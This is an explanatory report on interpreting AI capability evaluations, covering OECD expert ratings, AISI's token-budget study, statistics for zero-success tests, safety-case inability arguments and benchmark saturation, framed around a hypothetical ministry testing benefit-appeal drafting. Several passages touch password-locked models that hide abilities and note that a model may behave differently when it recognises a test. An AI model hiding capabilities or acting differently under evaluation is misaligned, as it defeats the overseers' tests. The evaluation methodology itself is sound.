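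The OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, a chapter of that report, explains the method. The experts rated each question from 0% ("AI cannot do it") to 100%. The majority decided each question, not counting those who answered "maybe" or "don't know". The experts had to imagine that a team had up to a year and a million dollars to adapt existing techniques to the test, rather than rate a product.

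| Difficulty of the literacy questions | Solvable by AI, 2016 | Solvable by AI, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 20% | 70% |
| All questions | 55% | 80% |

The gain was 25 percentage points overall but much larger on the hardest questions. There were only 12 of these, so a few votes could change that figure a lot. Even so, a curriculum designed in 2016 on the assumption that machines could not handle difficult texts would have been out of date within five years. The OECD chapter *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* attributes the gain to the large pre-trained language models that appeared from 2018.

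In numeracy, the 2021 experts judged that AI could solve 66% of the questions, which was lower than the 2016 experts' rating. The OECD calls a real decline in ability implausible and concludes that ability had probably changed little. It suggests that the 2016 experts may have been too optimistic because there was little research on such problems at the time.

The experts in 2021 also had different kinds of AI system in mind when they rated the numeracy test. Five thought AI could solve most of the test and five thought it could solve little of it, so a single vote often decided the result. In discussion, they agreed on much of the substance. Both groups thought that a team could build a separate narrow program for each type of problem, but that nobody could yet build one system with general mathematical ability. The percentage calculated from their majority votes therefore reflected a misunderstanding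 about which kind of system they were rating.

The reading procedure fails at the first step on a rating like this, because there is no model to look up. One advantage is that nobody can blame the result on the OECD's choice of model or prompt. But the assessment can't be rerun on a newer model, and its results can differ between rounds because the experts pictured different things.

The 11 experts gave their ratings about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The report came out after the release, with a box on ChatGPT added. The experts had expected AI to solve both tests in full by 2026.

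That forecast was for this year, and the nearest check with real models uses a different test, PISA, which the OECD gives to 15-year-olds. OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved 73% of the PISA reading questions. OECD's *Putting AI to the test* compared two versions of GPT with pupils. Both beat the average pupil in reading and science, and their mathematics was improving quickly. These scores cannot confirm the forecast for adults, and the 73% is not comparable with the experts' 80% because the questions are different. They do show how soon the experts' assessment went out of date. The experts had imagined a year of custom engineering, and about a year later a general chatbot was answering most questions on a similar test. The OECD has since developed broader AI Capability Indicators.

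### Four findings after publication

The ministry could ask of each paper in its folder what happened next. For four well-known negative findings, the answers differ a good deal.

A new kind of model changed the assessment of planning ability. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) asked models to produce plans for simple problems like those used in planning competitions. They tested the models alone, as a source of suggestions for a planning program, and as assistants to people. One standard problem, Blocksworld, asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. *PlanBench* reports that even GPT-4 failed most of the test cases built on it. The paper made clear when its conclusion applied, stating that language models were ineffective at such reasoning "as of right now".

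In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, the same group (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September of that year and found a large improvement. The preview version of o1 solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems. When the group disguised the same problems by giving the objects and actions unrelated names, it solved 52.8%, where earlier models had solved less than 5%. On problems with more blocks and longer plans, it solved fewer than a quarter. The earlier finding was therefore out of date for short plans but still held, in weaker form, for long ones.

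Someone who read only the title could still have been misled. The researchers class o1 as a "large reasoning model" (LRM), a new kind of system, so "LLMs still can't plan" remains true in their vocabulary, but most officials would call o1 a language model. The 2024 result also covers only o1, and as of October 2026 it is two years old. Quoting it now as a limit of current models would repeat the mistake.

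When a study measures how much AI helps people, its results go out of date as both the people and the tools change. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* in July 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

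METR started a follow-up later that year and described its problems in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to work about 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited programmers seemed only 4% faster. METR had little trust in these numbers because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and either stayed away or held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so the tasks that would have shown the largest benefit were the most likely to be missing. The original slowdown remains a sound result about 16 people using early-2025 tools, but it probably does not describe programmers today, and the follow-up is too weak to measure the change.

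The biology trial has had no such follow-up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks gave a best estimate that models multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a range from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

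In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models greatly helped novices with biology tasks done at a computer. Novices with the models got over 17% right, against about 5% for those with only the internet. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, but the paper's headline figure is "4.16×", which comes with an interval for an odds ratio. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without. The exception was a set of long written virology questions, on which both groups did about equally well.

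Neither study refutes the other, because answering questions about an experiment is a different skill from keeping cells alive in a dish. A newspaper that reports the first trial as "AI doesn't help novices with biology" leaves out that it tested laboratory work and when it took place. The trial ran in the summer of 2025. Its result has not been overturned, but as of October 2026 there seems to have been no comparable trial with models from 2026.

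The most recent of the four concerns research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave AI agents the central question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors then graded the agents' work. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have found the answers in their training text or online.

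The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had much the same result. This is a good negative finding because the models are named, they had a generous budget, they could not have memorised the task, and the parts the agents could do are distinguished from the parts they could not.

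The evidence also covers only two papers. The graders had spent months on their own answers to these questions and may have judged different answers too harshly. Saying that the finding has "held so far" means little after three months, because at the pace described in the previous section, one or two new models have probably taken the lead on the ECI since July. The ministry should file the finding with its date and the names of its models, and expect to replace it soon.

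### Mistaken claims of ability, and good reasons to test a weaker model

It would also be a mistake to dismiss every negative finding as out of date. The OECD's 2016 numeracy rating seems to have credited AI with too much ability. The claim in its later report that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy also rests on expert votes about an imagined system, rather than on answers from a real one. A ministry that cut its staff because of such a claim would be relying on even weaker evidence than the law journal's 40 files.

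Claims that a model can do something therefore need the same checks. A supplier who tells the ministry that "AI can now decide appeals" should be able to name the model, the date and the configuration, and say who marked the decisions. Age matters less for a reported success than for a reported failure, but the ministry would have to buy that model in that configuration, or check that its successor can still do the task.

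There are also good reasons to test a model that is behind the frontier. A school that wants to know what its pupils can currently do with AI should test the free chatbots they use rather than an expensive research agent. A hospital may be allowed to use only models that run on its own computers. In both cases the weaker model is the right one to test, as long as the conclusion is about that model. *Frontier Lag* allows for this in its reporting checklist, which asks authors to declare whether their claim concerns the frontier or a model in ordinary use. A paper on a small model would pass if it claimed to describe ordinary use, but not if it claimed to describe the frontier.

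The audit was also meant to measure the second kind of gap, by comparing each paper's model with the best one available at a moderate price, but it lacked the historical prices, so this comparison was not run. Its 10.45-point gap is relative to the best model anyone could use, and the gap relative to the best model a typical hospital or school could afford may be much smaller.

In the constructed example, cost is a weak reason for the ministry to limit its choice of models. A long attempt by a strong model can cost a few dollars, far less than eight hours of a caseworker's time, so the ministry could pay for a very good model and still save money. The law on personal data is a better reason, since claimants' medical records may not be allowed to leave government computers. If so, the ministry should keep one finding on the models it can lawfully use today, for decisions about this year's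 work, and another on the frontier, because the staffing plan runs for five years and the models it is allowed to use in year three could well be as good as today's best.

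## Testing hard enough that a failure means something

None of the papers in the hypothetical ministry's folder tested a current model on benefit appeals, so the ministry decides to run its own test. A bad result will be useful only if the ministry defines a good result beforehand and tries about as hard to get one as a competent supplier would.

### Writing a finding that someone can refute

The claim "AI can't decide benefit appeals" is almost impossible to refute, because anyone who makes it can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the appeal was easy or the draft wasn't quite good enough. A finding of inability rules out those replies by specifying seven things in writing. In the invented example, "Model A" stands for the developer's exact name for a release.

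| Part of the finding | The ministry's wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Draft a decision on a disability-benefit appeal that takes a caseworker about eight hours |
| Success criterion | Two experienced caseworkers, who do not know who wrote the draft, both judge the outcome and the reasons correct |
| Success rate | 80% of appeals |
| Models | Model A |
| Configuration | Reasoning mode on, a search tool for the benefit regulations, the supplier's standard scaffold, one attempt |
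| Token budget | 2 million tokens per appeal |
| Date | September 2026 |

The finding would then be that in September 2026 Model A, in this configuration and with this budget, drafted correct decisions on fewer than 80% of such appeals. A critic can refute it by running the same configuration on similar appeals and getting clearly more than 80% right. If the critic needs ten times as many tokens to do this, the finding is still true, but the ministry has a good reason to replace it.

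The 80% pass mark needs its own justification. Suppose the ministry has worked out that below this rate, finding and repairing the bad drafts would take longer than writing every decision by hand. It should also slip some of its own caseworkers' decisions into the pile for marking. If the markers accept only 85% of those, a model that reaches 80% is nearly as good as the staff. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) recommend the same kind of comparison for tests of hacking skill, with the pass mark based on how well people do the tasks without AI.

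The ministry should settle the wording of each criterion before anyone sees a draft, because it is easy to tighten or relax it afterwards without noticing. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for this reason, and *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a registration and reporting protocol for AI evaluations.

### What zero successes show

In the constructed example, the ministry draws 60 closed appeals at random from the past year, and Model A gets none of them right. Its true success rate on such appeals could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the probability of failing all 60 would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If it were 10%, the probability would be about 0.2%.

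The usual upper bound is the success rate at which all 60 attempts would fail only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 4.9%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the 95% upper bound after no successes in *n* cases is about 3/*n*, which is 5% here. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for samples of more than 30. A ministry that wants more certainty can use another confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. At 99%, the bound for 60 failures is 7.4%.

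The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work for 60 failures and no successes. It multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, so it gives a margin of zero, which would mean the model can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using that formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a study reports that a drug caused none. In the ministry's test, the rare event is a correct draft, which the markers might miss. If they wrongly reject one correct draft in five, the bound rises from 4.9% to 6.1%.

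Running the model five times on each appeal would produce 300 drafts. If all 300 were wrong, the rule of three would seem to give a bound of 1%, but the 300 drafts are not 300 independent cases. A model that misreads a doctor's letter on its first attempt will probably misread it again. In the extreme case, 300 attempts at a single appeal would say almost nothing about other appeals. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models:

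design effect = 1 + ρ × (attempts per appeal − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same appeal. If ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, and the 300 drafts are equivalent to about 71 independent ones. The ministry cannot estimate ρ when every attempt has failed, so it should count appeals rather than drafts and keep the 5% bound. The extra attempts still strengthen the finding, because the 5% bound now applies to the share of appeals that the model gets right at least once in five tries.

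Appeals can also resemble one another. If 20 of the 60 depend on the same regulation, a model that misunderstands it will fail all 20. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having one-ninth as many independent cases, so 60 related appeals would give about as much information as seven independent ones. The ministry should therefore draw its files from many offices and kinds of dispute.

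The bound applies only to the configuration that produced the drafts. Because the ministry drew the 60 appeals at random from a known pile, their results can be generalized to the rest of the pile, but not to other token budgets or scaffolds, which it did not sample at random. Failure at 2 million tokens therefore can't be used to calculate a limit on what happens at 20 million.

Suppose the ministry raises the budget to 20 million tokens, changes nothing else and reruns the same 60 appeals. Model A gets nine right, or 15%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 26%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the two runs differ on nine appeals and the larger budget did better on all nine. If the budget made no difference, that would happen about once in 512 times.

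| Claim about Model A | After 0 of 60 at 2 million tokens | After 9 of 60 at 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% at 2 million tokens | Holds | Still holds |
| Below 5% at any budget | Untested | False |
| Below 80% at 20 million tokens | Untested | Holds, with an upper bound of 26% |
| Below 80% at any budget | Untested | Untested above 20 million |

The ministry's written finding is still true because it stated the budget used in the test. After the first run, an official might well have told the minister that "Model A cannot draft correct decisions", which would have turned out to be false even without a new release. A success rate of 15% is still too low to save staff time, but changing one setting raised it from zero, so the ministry does not yet know how well the model can do.

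### The token-budget study

In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined this problem in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The main experiment tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted five benchmarks using the same simple scaffold, with total budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt.

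Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other, the software reported whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, gave a partial score. In both conditions, the model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary written by the model. A separate model ended the attempt if the latest answers were all equivalent.

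The study compared scores at these budgets with scores at the budgets evaluators usually allow. The usual budgets are partly estimates, because many published evaluations don't state a token limit. They vary for the two programming benchmarks, so the table shows those gains from the top of the usual range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain in percentage points |
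|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

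The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are partly due to that choice of starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. An evaluator using a token budget at the lower end of the usual range would therefore have substantially underestimated performance. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems per model. Some newer models may also have been trained on these problems.

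HealthBench is the clearest case where a larger budget made no difference, as all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and little where feedback is weak. It warns that its scaffold or its automatic marker, a small older model, could also be responsible for the plateau. Weighing a claimant's medical evidence may be more like HealthBench than like programming, so results on appeals could also be flat. The ministry can find out only by trying several budgets.

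AISI also used earlier results, collected only with feedback, from two sets of hacking tasks. One was a suite of 71 short challenges, which ten models attempted with up to 50 million tokens each. The other was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which five models attempted with up to 100 million tokens each. On the short challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the token limit.

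Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model submit more answers raised the share of questions it solved by 25.2 percentage points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Most employers could only let a model retry without that feedback, because nobody knows the right decision on a new appeal until someone has worked it out.

The scoring was also generous, because a task counted as solved if any answer submitted during the attempt was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A caseworker who receives only one draft per appeal would see the lower success rate.

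### How later generations differed

The study divided the improvement between generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts, so one lucky success does not count. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it uses to solve them.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded The Last Ones because it is a single task. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the short hacking challenges, the gains were concentrated among the harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks but did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Progress therefore came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less from using fewer tokens on each.

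Some losses don't show up in these averages. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The comparison of generations also covers only two companies, with three models each in the main experiment.

### Why a fixed budget can hide progress

Suppose that a typical appeal in the constructed example takes about 15 million tokens to decide correctly. With that many tokens, an older model would succeed on 10% of appeals and its successor on 60%. A ministry that tests both models with only 2 million tokens per appeal would measure a 0% success rate for each and report no progress.

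AISI found a weaker form of this effect in its hacking tasks. It estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

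Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. According to AISI, the tokens needed grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At roughly that rate, an eight-hour task would need 12 to 16 million tokens, far more than the ministry's first budget.

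That estimate is very rough because it scales from a single task, and AISI has checked the relationship only for hacking and software. AISI's figures are also not very consistent. The fitted relationship implies that an hour-long task needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but AISI also says the one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and the hour-long one takes millions. AISI also found that two of the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, completed nearly all the longest tasks in its hacking suite, which take people up to 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens. The ministry's first budget may therefore have been far too small or nearly enough.

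A fixed budget is still useful for comparing new results with old ones. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for this reason.

A tester can learn more by recording how many tasks a model has solved after 1 million tokens, 2 million, 5 million and so on, and plotting the results. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound. The study calls growth weak when it falls below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. With 60 appeals, one more correct decision adds 1.7 points, so the ministry could not detect growth that slow. If it doubled the budget again and the model still failed all 51 appeals it had failed before, the ministry could conclude only that doubling the budget probably corrects fewer than 6% of such failures.

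A flat curve has several possible causes. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off after completing few steps, while the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of them. A limit on time or on the number of actions can also flatten a curve. Records of failed attempts help distinguish these cases. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than nine in ten unsolved attempts ended because the model was repeating itself. On TerminalBench, more than a third ended because the model ran out of tokens, and those are the failures that a larger budget might fix.

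Performance may never level off completely, so testers may have to stop before it does. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents improved over the whole range, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller gain than the one before.

Two models with the same budget may also use it very differently. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 out of 1 using an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million.

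### Prompts, tools, scaffolds and training

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance on a task, and a larger token budget is only one form of it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists others, including better prompts, external tools, choosing the best of several answers, and scaffolds in which copies of a model criticise each other's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty would have. The main choices in the constructed example might look like this.

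| Choice | Failure it could repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The draft ignores one of the grounds of appeal | A few days of a caseworker's and a programmer's time |
| Tools | The draft cites a regulation that Parliament has repealed | Secure access to an up-to-date legal database |
| Scaffold | The model loses track of a 300-page file | Weeks of programming |
| Repeated attempts | The model gets an appeal right only occasionally | More tokens, and a way to pick out the correct draft |
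| Fine-tuning (further training on examples) | The model knows the law but applies the wrong standard of proof | Hundreds of good past decisions, specialist staff and access to the model's training |

The best test method can depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several methods on fifteen hard programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4 and giving each method the same number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, picking the best of several independent answers solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model tested and revised one answer solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93% and picking the best answer solved 78%. Fifteen tasks and one model are too few to show which method is better in general, but the results show that a tester who tries only one method at one token limit may choose badly.

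Repeated attempts can make a model look more useful than it is. In AISI's study, splitting the budget for Humanity's Last Exam into ten attempts raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61%, when a question counted as solved if any of the ten answers was correct. On FrontierMath, the same split added only three points, and it lowered the score for some of the newest models. If the ministry received ten drafts per appeal and one was correct, a caseworker would still have to find it, which could take longer than writing the decision.

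Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts do not. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) set up a controlled test of this by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability returned. The paper notes that fine-tuning cannot show what a model would gain from tools or a scaffold. A tester who fine-tunes a model thoroughly may therefore still miss an easy improvement.

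The ministry should make all these adjustments on a separate practice set of perhaps 30 appeals and keep the 60 test files for the final run. Otherwise it might write prompts that suit those particular files and overestimate how well the model does on others. Someone should check whether each failure in the practice set had a trivial cause, such as a crashed search tool or a draft cut off in mid-sentence, that is unrelated to the model's legal skill. METR's *autonomy evals guide* has testers correct such failures even during the final run. METR hopes that a small, experienced team can complete this work within a month, but calls it labour-intensive.

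Goemans and colleagues suggest that, for the most demanding cases, testers should keep revising prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until trivial failures have disappeared from the practice set and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, testers should also know of no method that would predictably produce a large gain. They should keep records of their attempts and let someone independent review them.

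An employer can also use cost to decide when to stop testing. If a caseworker costs $50 an hour, an eight-hour appeal costs $400. AISI's study lists a cost limit of about $80 for attempts at The Last Ones that use up to 100 million tokens. At a similar price, running all 60 appeals with that many tokens each would cost at most $4,800. Having two caseworkers each spend an hour marking every draft would cost $6,000. The ministry therefore has little reason to stop at 20 million tokens while the curve is rising. It can reasonably stop once a draft would cost as much as the $400 of caseworker time, because a model that succeeds only above that price would not change the staffing plan.

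No amount of effort removes every doubt, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### What an argument from inability assumes

AI developers face a harder version of the ministry's problem when they argue that a model is safe to release. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the main kinds of argument with a robber who won't steal a diamond. He may be an infant who cannot walk (inability), he may be in jail (control), or he may not steal even though he could (trustworthiness). A developer could also rely on the word of a credible AI adviser (deference). The inability argument is the only one that doesn't depend on restraints or good intentions.

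Goemans and colleagues provide a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. To argue that its model poses no unacceptable risk, the developer first picks the easiest ways the model could cause harm, such as helping a technically minded non-expert match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding flaws in critical infrastructure. It then chooses test puzzles that require similar skills, sets a pass mark and reports that the model fell short. For each step, the template lists reasons why the argument might fail. For example, the developer may have a commercial interest in choosing puzzles that the model does badly on.

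*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what must be true for such a failed test to support a conclusion about safety. The testers must have thought of every relevant route to harm. Any model that can do the dangerous task must also be able to pass the test tasks. The testers must also have elicited the model's abilities adequately. As in their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but not yet for a model acting on its own, which might find routes that no person would consider. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

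The ministry's argument has the same weak points, and the assumption about test tasks looks the most doubtful. The test measures whether Model A can draft a whole decision, but the staffing plan depends on how many hours of human work each appeal will need. A model that never produces a correct decision might still summarise the file and find the relevant rules, so a caseworker using it might finish in three hours instead of eight. The ministry could therefore hire far too many people even if all 60 results are right. It needs a second test, in which some caseworkers use the model and others do not, to measure the time they save.

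The objection remains that nobody can prove that a model can't do something, because nobody can try every configuration. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that there is no clear point at which testers have done enough. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have uncovered hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release.

A decision rarely depends on what a model could do with unlimited effort. Google DeepMind asks testers to match what a motivated bad actor would do, though it leaves open how much effort that requires. Goemans and colleagues require less elicitation when the expected attacker is an amateur than when it is a government. Testers can therefore specify the user as well as the model when they report a finding. The ministry could say that a competent supplier, spending no more per appeal than a caseworker costs,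 cannot get Model A to decide 80% of appeals correctly. Testers can test that claim with finite effort.

This reply is weaker when testers don't know what resources the user has. Goemans and colleagues point out that a hostile government may hold secret data on software flaws, which would let it train a model better than the testers could. They recommend setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin for such surprises. For AI in general, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that inability arguments will become less important as models improve, because developers will be able to rule out fewer dangerous abilities.

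A supplier's resources are easier to estimate, but they change. If the price of tokens halves, a supplier can afford twice as many, and Model A may then pass a test it failed in September. The ministry should therefore record the price beside the token budget, because a price cut can overturn the finding even before a new model is released.

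## Choosing tests that will not soon be solved

The ministry in the constructed example would like to run its 60 appeals again every year. That will work only while the results still separate good models from better ones. Once every leading model drafts 58 or 59 of the appeals correctly, another run will show almost nothing about progress. The test also becomes useless if the correct decisions get into the models' training text, or if many answers in the marking scheme are wrong.

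### How a benchmark stops being informative

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together near its ceiling to distinguish the models. Saturation used to take years. Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, reports that computers took five years to overtake people on ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that began in 2010. GLUE, a 2018 test of language understanding, lasted one year, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted two. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tasks, appeared in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts reach with internet access.

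Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks, some a month old and some more than nine years old. For each one, they took the top score, s₁, and the fifth-highest, s₅, from a public leaderboard and calculated an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far apart two equally good models' scores would typically fall by luck:

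SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

The usual formula divides by n, the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n, which they call the effective size, so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items do not dominate the results. A benchmark with 400 items has an effective size of 20.

| First model | Fifth model | Standard error | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
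| 92% | 90% | 9.0 points | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 92% | 70% | 11.9 points | 1.85 | 0.03 |

Akhtar and colleagues treat an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. That count is much less reliable than the ranking of the benchmarks because it depends heavily on the square root in the formula. With all 400 items in the formula, the index for the two-point gap in the table drops from 0.95 to 0.38, below the threshold. When the researchers recalculated the index this way for their whole sample, the ranking barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

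The index also doesn't reflect how high the scores are. LiveBench, a regularly updated general benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79% on it. In the constructed example, the index would be at its maximum if five models each got none of the 60 appeals right, because there would be no gap between their scores. Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" for a benchmark on which the best models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling. A new kind of model may make such a benchmark useful again.

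Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 54.5% of those over five years old were, compared with 42.9% of those under two. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when all the factors were analyzed together. The other was size, with larger benchmarks less saturated. That result follows partly from the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index.

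In the study, benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example is ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles whose hidden rules people can usually work out. The study cites both the 2019 original and its 2025 successor under that name. By July 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had verified scores of about 98% on the original. Expert authorship therefore seems to delay saturation rather than prevent it.

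Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test items secret does not prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak. A better reason for secrecy is that it helps keep the answers out of models' training text, a benefit the index cannot measure.

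### How long two hard tests lasted

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath so that models would not solve it quickly. More than 60 mathematicians helped write about 300 original problems, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them unpublished. The leading models solved about 2% of the problems when the benchmark came out in November 2024. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, most of which professors and postdoctoral researchers developed over weeks. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Epoch AI once suggested on its website that some of these problems might resist AI for decades.

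| Edition of Tier 4 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| Original | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Original | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The jump from 38% to 75% partly reflects the change of edition. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the new edition corrected 12 problems and dropped seven. The configuration also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes GPT-5 Pro's result as a record by a single problem. For that result, the staff used the ordinary web app, with web search available, and graded the answers by hand.

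Progress within the corrected edition is clearer. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the scores for those two models. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the other 41. In September 2026 Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and 量子位 reports that Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, after 14 months.

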